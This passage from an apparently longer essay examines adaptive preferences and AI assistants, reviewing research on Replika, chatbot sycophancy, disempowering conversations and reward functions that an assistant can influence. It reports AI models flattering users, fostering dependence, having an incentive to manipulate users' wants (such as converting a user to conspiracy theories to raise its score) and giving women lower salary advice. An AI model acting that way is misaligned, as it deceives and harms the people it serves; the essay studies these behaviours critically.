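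The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but the difference had disappeared by day 21. One explanation is that lonely people stop hoping for company and a chatbot revives the hope, much as the factory gave Elster's villager new ambitions. Another is that the chatbot creates a desire for company that it doesn't satisfy. The survey measured only whether people wanted someone to talk to "right now", so the results fit both explanations.

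People's own reports were also of little use in judging how Replika affected them. Those who saw it as more humanlike were much more likely to report that it had improved their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. But seeing it as more humanlike was not significantly related to their scores on a standard questionnaire about social health.

*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, examines 36,027 turns of conversation between 52 of these Replika users and their chatbots. Its central finding is that users' preference for the chatbot did not correlate with their wellbeing. People tended to like Replika more if they treated it as a close companion, praised it, criticized themselves or kept returning to the same negative thoughts. Largely different signs of distress were associated with worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness.

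Among the 52 people in the thesis, those who liked Replika most were doing neither better nor worse than the others. If users' preferences were reliable evidence of what was good for them, those people should have been doing better. But with a sample this small, a correlation would need to reach roughly 0.27 to be statistically significant, so the thesis could easily have missed a weak connection in either direction.

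A more basic reply is that a person could enjoy Replika the way people enjoy detective novels, without needing it to raise their self-esteem. Liking the chatbot would then be good evidence that it was entertaining, but no evidence that it relieved loneliness. This reply works for a product sold as entertainment, but not for one sold as a cure for loneliness.

### Flattery and other things people rate highly

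People liked being agreed with long before AI, but chatbots seem to supply a lot of agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the community had decided against the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

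Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own life with either a flattering model or a disapproving one. On seven-point scales, those who got the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right and about half a point lower for willingness to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use it again.

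Kirk and colleagues found that using AI created a want, whereas Cheng and colleagues mostly found that a product could satisfy a want people already had. The two findings are probably connected. When Kirk and colleagues steered their model from very cold to very warm, its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. A company that set out only to make its chatbot friendlier might therefore also make it more flattering.

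A preference for a flattering adviser may also depend on a mistake. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". Someone who prefers an adviser because they wrongly think it is impartial doesn't meet Hausman's condition of true beliefs. The mistake may be hard to correct. In one of the experiments, people trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a human, but the advice influenced them just as much.

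The disapproving model was rather harsh, however. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it is not surprising that people preferred the flattering model. The experiments had no neutral model, partly because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. So it is unclear how much people would prefer flattery to a polite adviser who thought they were half right.

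Evidence from ordinary use avoids this problem but has others. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to sort 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind of severe case, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. In some of them, the assistant wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent unchanged.

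The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average.

Where there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were well below average if users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that they later felt was not really theirs, but still above average if they had come to believe something false. The low ratings are weak evidence that people stop approving once they see what has happened, because the researchers often identified those users by their expressions of regret. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because it suggests that people can go on approving of a conversation that misled them.

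These ratings don't show what people would have thought of a different answer to the same question, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. A user who gives a high rating after deferring to an AI also isn't necessarily making a mistake. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them, as the novice nun has done, and would object to her choice only if it led her to false beliefs or away from her own values.

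### What the chatbot replaces

Tappin objects to much of this research on the grounds that a chatbot is harmful or beneficial only compared with what a person would have done otherwise. Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with Reddit users, advice columnists and a model instructed to disapprove. But someone who has quarrelled with their sister is more likely to call a friend, who may take their side even more readily than a chatbot.

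Tappin describes an experiment on loneliness in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while YouTube and sitting alone didn't reduce it. In another experiment, people who talked to GPT-4 every day for a week were less lonely on most days than people who didn't. Neither experiment compared the chatbot with time spent with friends or family, the comparison that matters most for the lonely man because he is turning that time down.

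Tappin is right that we can't tell whether chatbots harm people without knowing what they replace, but the right comparison depends on who is deciding. A user chooses between the chatbot and a phone call to a friend, while a developer mostly chooses between versions of the chatbot and so needs the comparison between warm and cold models. If a slightly cooler version would be just as helpful and leave fewer people dependent, the developer can't justify the warmer one on the grounds that it is better than YouTube.

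Tappin also notes that the alternatives to a chatbot may change as more people use AI. A friend someone would have called may be busy with their own chatbot. If that became common, human company would be scarcer, and wanting a chatbot could become an ordinary adaptation to deprivation.

### The lonely man

Several histories could have led to the lonely man's request. He might have gone ten years without an invitation, decided he was not a sociable person, and kept that opinion when a new colleague started inviting him out. His want would then be left over from deprivation, like that of the worker whom employers turned away for twenty years. The chatbot would only have filled evenings he was already spending alone.

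Alternatively, he might have had a reasonable social life until he started using the chatbot. At first he talked to it for ten minutes before bed. A year later he talks to it all evening, enjoys it less than he used to, and feels uneasy when he is away from it. In this case, the chatbot largely produced his desire to talk to it, and is part of the reason he is lonely.

Baber would probably suggest a third history, in which his preferences haven't changed. He would love an evening with good friends, but the people who invite him make fun of him, and the chatbot is better company. He may also like the chatbot for reasons unrelated to who is inviting him. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey respondent who confides in AI said it was easier to ask it questions "without feeling judged".

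The first two histories can easily combine. He turns to the chatbot because he is lonely, the chatbot gives him a reason to stay in, and each invitation he declines makes the next one less likely. After a year of this there may be no invitations left, and he will actually be short of company, whereas at the start he only felt that he was. By then it would be very hard for anyone, including him, to tell how much of his want came from the lack of company and how much from the product.

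The trials can't establish the cause in any one person's case. Judging from the odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report, about 27% of people who discussed personal matters with a warm model ended up wanting it more and liking it less, compared with about 18% of people who discussed politics with a cold model. So about two thirds of the people in the first group who ended up that way would probably have done so even with the cold model and the political topics. If the lonely man shows the same pattern, the chatbot's warmth may be the cause, but it probably isn't.

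He has a right to stay in whatever the history of his want, but that history still affects how much weight the want deserves. His wish to spend more time with the chatbot is poor evidence that doing so is good for him if he is enjoying it less and less, but much better evidence if he has tried both going out and staying in and is happier at home. Enoch's account also gives some reason to treat the two causes differently. Loneliness is often nobody's fault, but a company that deliberately exploited it would be wronging him. So the company's influence could make the want less his own even if loneliness contributed more to it.

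### Whether a developer can cite a want that its product created

Companies often defend their products by pointing out that people want them. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a paper on relationships between people and AI, reports that many users complained when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025. The company then temporarily brought the model back and tried to make its successor, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier".

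Elster doubted that satisfying a preference could justify the arrangement that had produced it, and a similar doubt applies here. Suppose a company sells a lip balm that dries out people's lips. Its customers do want more of it, and their lips would hurt without it. But high sales don't show that the balm is good for them, because it would sell well even if it only created its own demand.

A user's wish to keep a chatbot is weaker evidence that it helps them if users also want to keep chatbots that merely keep them attached. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be either kind, and 80% of users want to keep one that helps them. If only 20% want to keep the other kind, then learning that a typical user wants to keep this chatbot makes it 80% likely that it helps. If 70% want to keep the other kind, the probability is only 53%, barely above the initial 50%.

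The developer could object that other people introduce us to nearly everything worth wanting. Few children long to play Schubert before somebody teaches them the piano, and nobody thinks worse of the teacher for pointing out that a pupil now loves it. This is a good objection to the idea that a want counts for nothing if a product created it. But the teacher can also point out that the pupil plays better, still enjoys it a year later, and would probably be pleased to learn how the teacher got them interested. A developer with similar evidence can cite its users' wants with much more confidence. A developer that trained a chatbot to tell users it missed them, because this brought them back, might not want those users to find out.

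The discount should also be in proportion to the product's effect, so a developer can fairly cite the demand that it didn't create. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm model raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100 compared with a cold one. A third of the participants in the longer trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before it began. Some of those wants may have come from other AI products, but most of the demand does not seem to come from the warmth of any one model.

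It might also matter whether the developer knew. A company that accidentally made its model flattering by training it on users' ratings has a better excuse than one that did so deliberately. It isn't certain that such training has this effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores answers during training in place of human judges, on 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering. But now that researchers have published evidence that people rate disempowering conversations highly, a developer can't treat high ratings as proof that its model isn't harming users.

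Only the developer's argument is weak. The lonely man can still cite his want as a reason to spend the evening as he likes, because it is his evening, but the company can't use that reason to justify how it designed the chatbot.

A company may need to take a want into account even if it should never have created it. The lip balm company shouldn't stop selling overnight and leave its customers with sore lips. Similarly, people attached to a model may suffer when it disappears, and a developer that encouraged the attachment has more reason than anyone to give them warning and time to adjust. So if users missed GPT-4o mainly because its warmth had made them attached to it, their complaints were a good reason to bring it back for a while, but a much weaker reason to make the next model warmer.

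## Why some researchers reject user preferences as the target of alignment

A developer that trains an assistant to satisfy users' preferences must decide what to do when those preferences change, especially if the assistant helped change them. Much work on AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act on what people want or value, has avoided this problem by assuming that preferences stay the same. Researchers represent what a person wants with a *reward function*, which scores each thing an AI system might do, and train the system to get the highest total score.

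Economists made the same assumption for decades. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1977 article in which George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that assuming differences in taste had never explained any significant behaviour. Elster was one of the exceptions. Since alignment researchers borrowed their models of preference largely from economics and decision theory, Sen's objections to those models apply to AI with little change.

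Gabriel cites Sen on the dangers of relying on preferences alone, and favours an AI that does "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society". This gives preferences less authority, but it doesn't settle how an AI should treat adaptive preferences. Deprivation can also shape people's moral views, and the society that taught the hungry woman in Enoch's example to eat last presumably believes that she should.

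### What better information can't fix

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton quote Gabriel's proposal and offer a narrower one. They object to *preferentism*, a term they take from Baber and use to mean treating preferences as the basic thing that AI should serve. They think people work out their preferences from their values and reasons, and reach different results in different situations. They accept that satisfying preferences is a reasonable goal for a narrow job such as planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh time against comfort. They think it is a poor goal for an assistant that helps somebody with everything for years, because that person's preferences will change.

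Some of these changes are easy to handle. If people's preferences change because they have learned something, an assistant can aim at their informed preferences. The women in Andhra Pradesh would presumably have asked for clean water sooner if they had known that their conditions were unhealthy. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this only a partial solution. Citing Sen and Nussbaum, they ask what an assistant should do for someone whose preferences have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Such a person may already know the relevant facts, so the adapted preferences need not be better informed than the old ones. If Nussbaum is right about Jayamma, a model of her informed preferences might reproduce the preferences she had.

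An assistant that serves a person's current preferences may have an incentive to change them. It could instead combine the person's past, present and future preferences, but someone would have to decide how much each counts. Suppose a woman wanted to be an engineer at seventeen, was refused admission to engineering school, and is content with her family life at forty. If the assistant gives enough weight to her earlier preference, it will urge her to leave a life that suits her, but if it gives that preference no weight, it will treat the school's refusal as no loss.

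Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. It should allow for uncertainty about what the person wants, and not assume that a preference in one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it should help the person decide without pretending to know which option is best. When a person's values conflict with a passing request, it should put the values first, and it should let those values change without manipulating them. It should also respect other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

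In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters mostly judge whether a model's answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, and don't report what they would want as users. So developers already train models on standards, even if they call the ratings preferences.

The proposal helps with adaptive preferences because an assistant can mention an option without first deciding whether a want is authentic. It gives less guidance on which changes in a person's values to welcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow change through "normatively acceptable forms" of reflection and exploration, but people disagree about which forms are acceptable, and the proposal leaves the standards to negotiation among everyone affected. Robeyns's worry about lists of capabilities applies here too, since people who expect little may not ask for much.

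### When an assistant can change how it is scored

Carroll and colleagues describe the problem mathematically. They extend a standard model of decisions over time, the Markov decision process, which has five main ingredients:

- The *state*, *s*, is the situation at a given moment.
- An *action*, *a*, is something the AI system can do.
- The *transition function* gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another.
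- The *reward function* scores each action in each state.
- A *policy* is a complete plan that specifies what the system does in every state it might reach.

They also add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers everything that affects how the person judges an action, including their wants, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. They call this model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process.

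Someone now has to choose which cognitive state does the judging. Slightly simplified, two of the possible totals over a period are:

- *Real-time reward*: the sum of *R*(θₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), in which the person's wants at each time *t* judge what happens at that time.
- *Initial reward*: the sum of *R*(θ₀, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), in which the wants the person had at the start judge everything.

Suppose a woman wants to spend her evenings learning Portuguese. Over two weeks, her assistant can either help her study, which doesn't change what she wants, or steer her towards quiz shows until she prefers them.

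| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, each week judged by the wants she has that week | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering, both weeks judged by her original wants | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Leaving her wants alone | 6 | 5 | 11 |

If the assistant leaves her wants alone, they stay the same, so the total is 11 whether we score by her wants at the time (real-time reward) or by her original wants. Under real-time reward, steering her totals 13, because she loses a little in the first week, when she still wants to study, but gains more in the second, when she loves quiz shows. By her original wants, steering totals only 5, because she has wasted the fortnight, even though she no longer minds.

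An assistant can manipulate a user without being told to if the total it maximises counts her new wants in full and it has a way to produce them. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an *incentive for influence* when every highest-scoring policy makes a person's wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. They argue that recommender systems have this incentive if developers train them to maximise clicks over time, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Trial evidence that using a chatbot can change what people want from it makes a similar incentive hard to dismiss for assistants.

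Making the system plan less far ahead can remove the incentive to steer the user. It does in the Portuguese example, where steering loses by 4 to 6 over one week. But in a more extreme example from Carroll and colleagues, planning three steps ahead is enough to create the incentive. Bob at first hates conspiracy theories, and a system can turn him into a believer. Showing him the theories scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, while leaving him alone scores 10 each time. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but converting him scores higher over three, by 100 to 30.

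One proof covers a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of wants and can't return to the original set after leaving it. If steering the person to the second set leads to a higher average score than the system could achieve without steering, then steering is the best policy over a long enough period, however much it lowers scores at first. Short horizons cause problems too, because a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which scores well immediately but disappoints people later.

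### Why the original wants are no general answer

Judging an assistant's plans by the wants people had before it influenced them gives the right result for the Portuguese learner. But it may not give the right result in a case with the same numbers and a different story.

The qualified worker wants help applying only for low-paid jobs, after employers turned them away from better ones for twenty years. If the assistant helps, the two weeks score 6 and 5. It could instead spend the first week showing the worker evidence that employers now hire people like them for better jobs. The worker finds this irritating, so that week scores 4. By the second week they want a better job, and applying for one scores 9 by their new wants and 1 by their old ones. Judging by the original wants again favours leaving those wants alone, by 11 to 5. But those wants came partly from the rejections, and the rule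 uses them to decide whether to show the worker that things have changed.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. But her example has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so no rule that uses only the scores can recommend both.

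They compare eight rules, including two of their own. The table applies these rules to the Portuguese learner and the worker, on the assumption that neither person's wants would have changed without the assistant. "Leave alone" means doing nothing.

| Rule | Which wants judge the plan | Choice in both stories |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Steer |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Steer, if the new wants give week 1 more than 2 |
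| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking one week ahead | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the set |
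| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | Leave alone |

Five of the eight rules protect the learner from quiz shows but also leave the worker with low-paid jobs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoUD, one of their own rules, may often recommend doing nothing. They conclude that developers must either accept this caution or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

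Following a user's original preferences can cause harm in other ways. Suppose a developer trains a therapy chatbot on the initial preferences of Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot will probably encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Following original preferences also doesn't always prevent an assistant from influencing the user. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that follows his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there after he has come to hate it.

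Carroll and colleagues show that scores alone are not enough, but not that every description of a person's preferences would be inadequate. The learner and the worker have the same scores, but the worker changed their mind because of evidence about jobs, which Elster would call learning, while the learner was just distracted. A model that recorded how each change happened could treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on leaving out such details, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the details that matter.

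### Separating good changes from bad ones

Some recent proposals try to account for what the scores leave out. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that interaction with AI inevitably shapes what people want, so they think developers should govern that influence. Their system would try to improve people's well-being, which it can only estimate, while obeying five constraints. Each constraint would catch some bad changes in what people want, but it is uncertain how much the constraints would help with adaptive preferences.

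The *inner coherence* constraint limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. It would count against an app that encourages a devoted father to work every weekend. But Enoch's hungry woman has no such conflict, and telling her that she deserves as much food as her husband might create the kind of conflict that the constraint limits.

*Reflective endorsement* is a test of whether people approve of what happened, based on the preferences they have at the end. The worker with a new job would probably pass, but so would the quiz-show fan and Bob the conspiracy theorist, because they now judge by their new preferences.

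*Bounded influence* restricts how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences, relative to a baseline such as minimal intervention. It limits good and bad changes equally. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, and say that intervention may then be necessary to preserve their agency. They do not explain how a system would identify these cases.

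*Epistemic integrity* requires that a system not make people's factual errors worse. This requirement would rule out converting Bob with falsehoods, and correcting errors could have helped the women in Andhra Pradesh. The requirement would do little for Jayamma, because Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from it, and whether her pay was fair is a moral question.

*Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. This is the most promising of the five for adaptive preferences, because the system can preserve someone's chance of a better job without deciding that they ought to want one. It is also the closest to Sen and Nussbaum's idea of a capability. But somebody must still judge which options matter, because a person can have many trivial options, such as a hundred television channels, and lack an important one, such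 as being able to leave home.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that developers should align AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments around them. A user might want meaningful connection, which a platform measures as daily active users and a market as quarterly revenue. The researchers propose *thick models of value*, which record what people care about and why, and try to distinguish values from addictions, fads and social pressure. In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make meaningful choices.

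They also suggest that a new value may be better than an old one if it corrects an error or omission in it, judged from the person's own perspective, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, respect for the listener might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Vasanti could say that her old view of marriage left out her right not to be beaten. This is a better test than asking whether she likes her new view, because she has to say what the old one missed.

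It is not decisive, though, because a woman who leaves a feminist group for a traditional marriage could also say that her old values left out duty. An observer who approves of only one of these changes needs another reason to call it an improvement. Edelman and colleagues may accept this result, since they want to avoid imposing a single idea of the good life. Kanwal and Tran complain that full-stack alignment is largely descriptive and provides no mechanism for training or controlling a system. Their complaint is partly fair, but Kanwal and Tran's own constraints leave open how to measure preferences and how much influence to allow.

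A proposal from Google DeepMind shows how easily a model can reward adaptation. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate people whose assistants pull them back towards their past values. Each person scores 1 if their values match their surroundings perfectly, and close to 0 if they are very far apart. When the surroundings change, a strong pull keeps people's values outdated, so the researchers suggest weakening it until people catch up.

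This makes sense if the surroundings are a new technology or an ageing population. But in a brick kiln that underpays women, a woman who thinks her pay is fair would get a high score, and one who objects would get a low one. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical prescriptions, and acknowledge that their model can't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. They add that strong ties to past values might protect people if, for example, society began to abandon human rights.

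### Whether a richer model of preferences would be enough

A preferentist could reply that these examples show only that simple models of preference fail. In support of this, Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen how to judge a person's whole history, an ordinary model with one fixed reward function can represent that choice, provided that each state includes everything that has happened so far. So changing preferences don't force anyone to abandon reward functions. But the proof doesn't show how to judge a history in the first place, so it can't settle whether steering the Portuguese learner is worth 13 or 5.

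A better reply is to include people's preferences about their own preferences. Suppose the learner hates being steered by an assistant and would take 3 points off for it. Steering then scores 13 − 3 = 10, which is less than the 11 for leaving her alone. Carroll and colleagues agree that it may help to let reward functions score changes in preferences directly, which their model does not do. This reply works well for manipulation, because people usually object to manipulation before it happens. It is much weaker for preferences shaped by deprivation, because the hungry woman might also take points off any assistant that tried to change her preference.

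The preferentist could also correct preferences for ignorance, addiction and bias. Edelman and colleagues object that someone has to decide what full information is and which conditions distort a choice, and that preferences alone don't determine either. Nussbaum made much the same objection to economists. It is a fair objection to anyone who thinks preferences are enough on their own, but the good-assistant standard also relies on outside values. A preferentist can accept a few of these values and still give the most weight to the person's own ranking.

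The practical difficulty is more serious. Carroll and colleagues argue that to learn what someone truly wants, a developer would need either to correct for every bias in that person's feedback or to get feedback from them in an ideal state of mind. They doubt that either is possible, so a real assistant will be working with preferences that still reflect some effects of habit and pressure. This doesn't refute preferentism as an ideal, and a rough correction may still be better than none.

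Baber's work gives preferentism its strongest support. If she is right that most of the people in Nussbaum's cases never changed their preferences, a good model of Vasanti's preferences would have ranked a safe home first even while she stayed with her husband, and an assistant that served those preferences would have looked for one. How often preferentism fails therefore depends on how often hardship changes what people want as well as what they think they can get, and there is little evidence on that. Where hardship has changed what someone wants, as Enoch supposes it has for the hungry woman, an assistant with a richer model of her preferences would predict her choices more accurately but would still help her eat less.

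## Whether an assistant can tell that a preference is adaptive

Premise 3 of the argument is that an AI assistant can recognise preferences that come from deprivation, habit or manipulation. Suppose the qualified worker writes, "Help me apply for these three warehouse jobs. I'm not interested in anything better paid." At least three different people could have sent this message:

- Someone with a considered preference, who used to manage a large team, hated it, and wants a job they can forget about at five o'clock.
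- Someone making a forced trade-off, who would love a better job but looks after their father during the day, and has found night shifts only at warehouses.
- Someone with an adaptive preference, who no longer wants a better job because employers turned them down for so many years.

The message fits all three equally well. To tell them apart, an assistant could try to find out whether the user would still want the same thing with more options, with better information, after reflecting on where the want came from, or after time away from the pressure that may have produced it.

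### Four tests for an adaptive preference

The most direct test is to offer the worker something better. If an employer offered a well-paid job with night shifts, the carer would take it, much as Vasanti took a safe home when her family offered one. But the former manager and the worker who has adapted might both refuse, and an assistant usually can't make such an offer. It could look at the worker's past applications, but a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people's choices show only how they rank the options they have. All three workers may have applied only for warehouse jobs for years.

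Giving the user information works best when the want depends on a factual mistake. If the worker thinks employers still reject people like them, and learns that this stopped last spring, the want may disappear. If it remains, that proves little about whether it is adaptive. Superson (2005) argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* that even full information does not exclude what she calls deformed desires, such as a woman's desire to be subservient. She adds a condition, inspired by Kant, that the desire be rational for someone who appreciates her own equal worth. This could help with a worker who thinks good jobs are for better people. But an assistant would first need to know how the worker regards themselves, and plenty of people with high self-respect don't want a career.

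For some choices, the necessary information doesn't exist. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that people facing transformative choices cannot know for themselves which option would be most valuable to them, and that even an unbiased AI that drew correct conclusions from all the available data could not supply this knowledge. This limit is serious for the novice nun, who might become a very different person outside the convent, but it matters less for a warehouse worker considering an office job.

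Another test is whether people still accept a want after thinking about where it came from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Christman now holds that a desire is not authentic if reflecting on its history would lead the person to judge it badly or feel bad about it. The worker might be angry about the rejections and still be happy with the want. Andrea Westlund asks instead whether people can answer to others for the norms they live by. An assistant could at least try this test through conversation, but it favours articulate people. The former manager may just say that they like warehouses, while the worker who has adapted talks fluently about work-life balance.

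Time away from the pressure would often provide the best evidence of whether a preference is adaptive, but this evidence is the hardest to get. Habits can outlast the pressure that created them, so a few months without rejections might change nothing. A longer absence brings new influences. If the worker wants a promotion after two years among ambitious colleagues, they may have recovered an old want or adapted to the new office. The lonely man could take a month away from his chatbot, but the chatbot couldn't observe the effect while he was away.

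The table shows how each of the three workers would probably respond.

| Test | Considered preference | Forced trade-off | Adaptive preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real offer of a better job with suitable hours | Declines | Accepts | May decline |
| News that employers have changed | Still wants warehouse work | Still needs night shifts | May want a better job |
| Reflection on how the want arose | Approves of it | Resents having so few options | May approve of it or disown it |
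| Time away from the pressure | Wants the same job | Applies for better jobs at once | May slowly change |

The tests identify forced trade-offs fairly well. They are much worse at separating an adaptive preference from a considered one, because someone who has thoroughly adapted can pass all four.

### What one conversation reveals

An assistant that can't run these tests has to infer the worker's circumstances from what they write. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested how much a single conversation reveals. They asked the model Kimi K2.6 to guess seven facts about the user in each of about 7,500 real chatbot conversations, and compared its guesses with a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Kimi beat this baseline only on gender (58.6 against 49.8 out of 100) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). On marital status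 it scored 58.3 against 59.3, and on education 33.0 against 59.7.

A stronger model might do better, and a conversation about job applications probably reveals more about someone's education than the conversations in this study did. But a model can't recover facts that a person left out, and someone can easily ask for help with a job application without mentioning twenty years of rejections.

### How often a detector would be right

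Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false flags if adaptive preferences were rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests for help applying for low-paid jobs, 50 express adaptive preferences. A detector that catches 80% of these 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 would raise 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, would be right.

In general, let *b* be the share of requests that express adaptive preferences, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of the other requests that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

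*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The next table changes these numbers. The figures for a detector with memory of past conversations are also invented.

| Detector and requests | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Detector catches all 50 adaptive preferences | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Only 10 requests in 1,000 are adaptive | 8 | 99 | 7% |
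| With memory: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| With memory, but only 10 in 1,000 are adaptive | 9 | 20 | 31% |

Catching every adaptive preference barely helps, because the false flags come from the 950 people whose preferences aren't adaptive. Memory helps mainly by reducing these false flags. For instance, an assistant that remembers that a worker chose to leave a management job is less likely to wrongly flag the worker's preference not to manage.

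The assistant could also use memory to choose which requests to check. Suppose it checks only requests from people who have described a long run of rejections, and 300 in every 1,000 of those requests express adaptive preferences. The original detector would then flag 240 requests correctly and 70 wrongly, so 77% of its flags would be correct. This works only if the detector relies on evidence other than the rejections, which would otherwise be counted twice.

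Nobody knows the real numbers. To measure them, researchers would need a large set of correctly sorted requests, and they would need something like the four tests to sort them.

### Whether memory would help

Real memory may be less reliable than in this example. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. The users rated 215 of these conclusions and judged 77% of them accurate. Some of the errors were of a kind that could easily affect the worker. The tool treated a detail from a job description that one user had pasted in as a fact about that user, and it treated another user's one-off request as a habit.

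Users' own ratings are an awkward measure for adaptive preferences, because a worker might sincerely reject a correct account of how they stopped wanting a better job.

There is better evidence that old conversations contain relevant facts. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 5,657 health conversations with ChatGPT from 427 people in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. When the scoring took into account what each person had revealed earlier, the share of answers rated high-risk was 1.35 to 1.64 times as high as when it didn't. But only 19% of the health conversations in Nigeria, and 29% in India, followed earlier ones that revealed something about the user.

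An assistant may also make little use of the facts it has. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), researchers added up to five facts about a user to requests for health and financial advice from Claude Sonnet 4. For highly vulnerable users, the safety of the advice rose from 3 out of 7 to almost 4. The advice still scored one point lower when the assessment considered the user's circumstances than when it didn't.

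Models can make the opposite mistake of using facts they should ignore. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, asked 15 models what people would feel in various situations. They removed any question whose answer might reasonably depend on who was asking. Adding a user's profile to memory still significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 91% of the questions right without a profile, 80% with the profile of a privileged user and 77% with the profile of a disadvantaged one.

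These are older models, and the profiles were deliberately irrelevant, whereas the worker's history of rejections is relevant to the request. But the result is a problem for premise 3, because several models did worst with disadvantaged users, whose preferences an assistant would have most reason to suspect of being adaptive.

### Advice that lowers a user's sights

If a detector relied on who a user seemed to be, its false flags would fall mostly on certain groups, such as disabled people, whose lives outsiders often misjudge. Models already give different advice to people who differ only in apparent identity. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries about job negotiations to four models. The candidates had the same qualifications, and only first names and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended lower salary targets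 for women, by an average of $5,820. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594.

The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They placed remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women than for men, and company shares, relocation assistance and salary increases higher for men. None of the candidates had mentioned children or said what they wanted.

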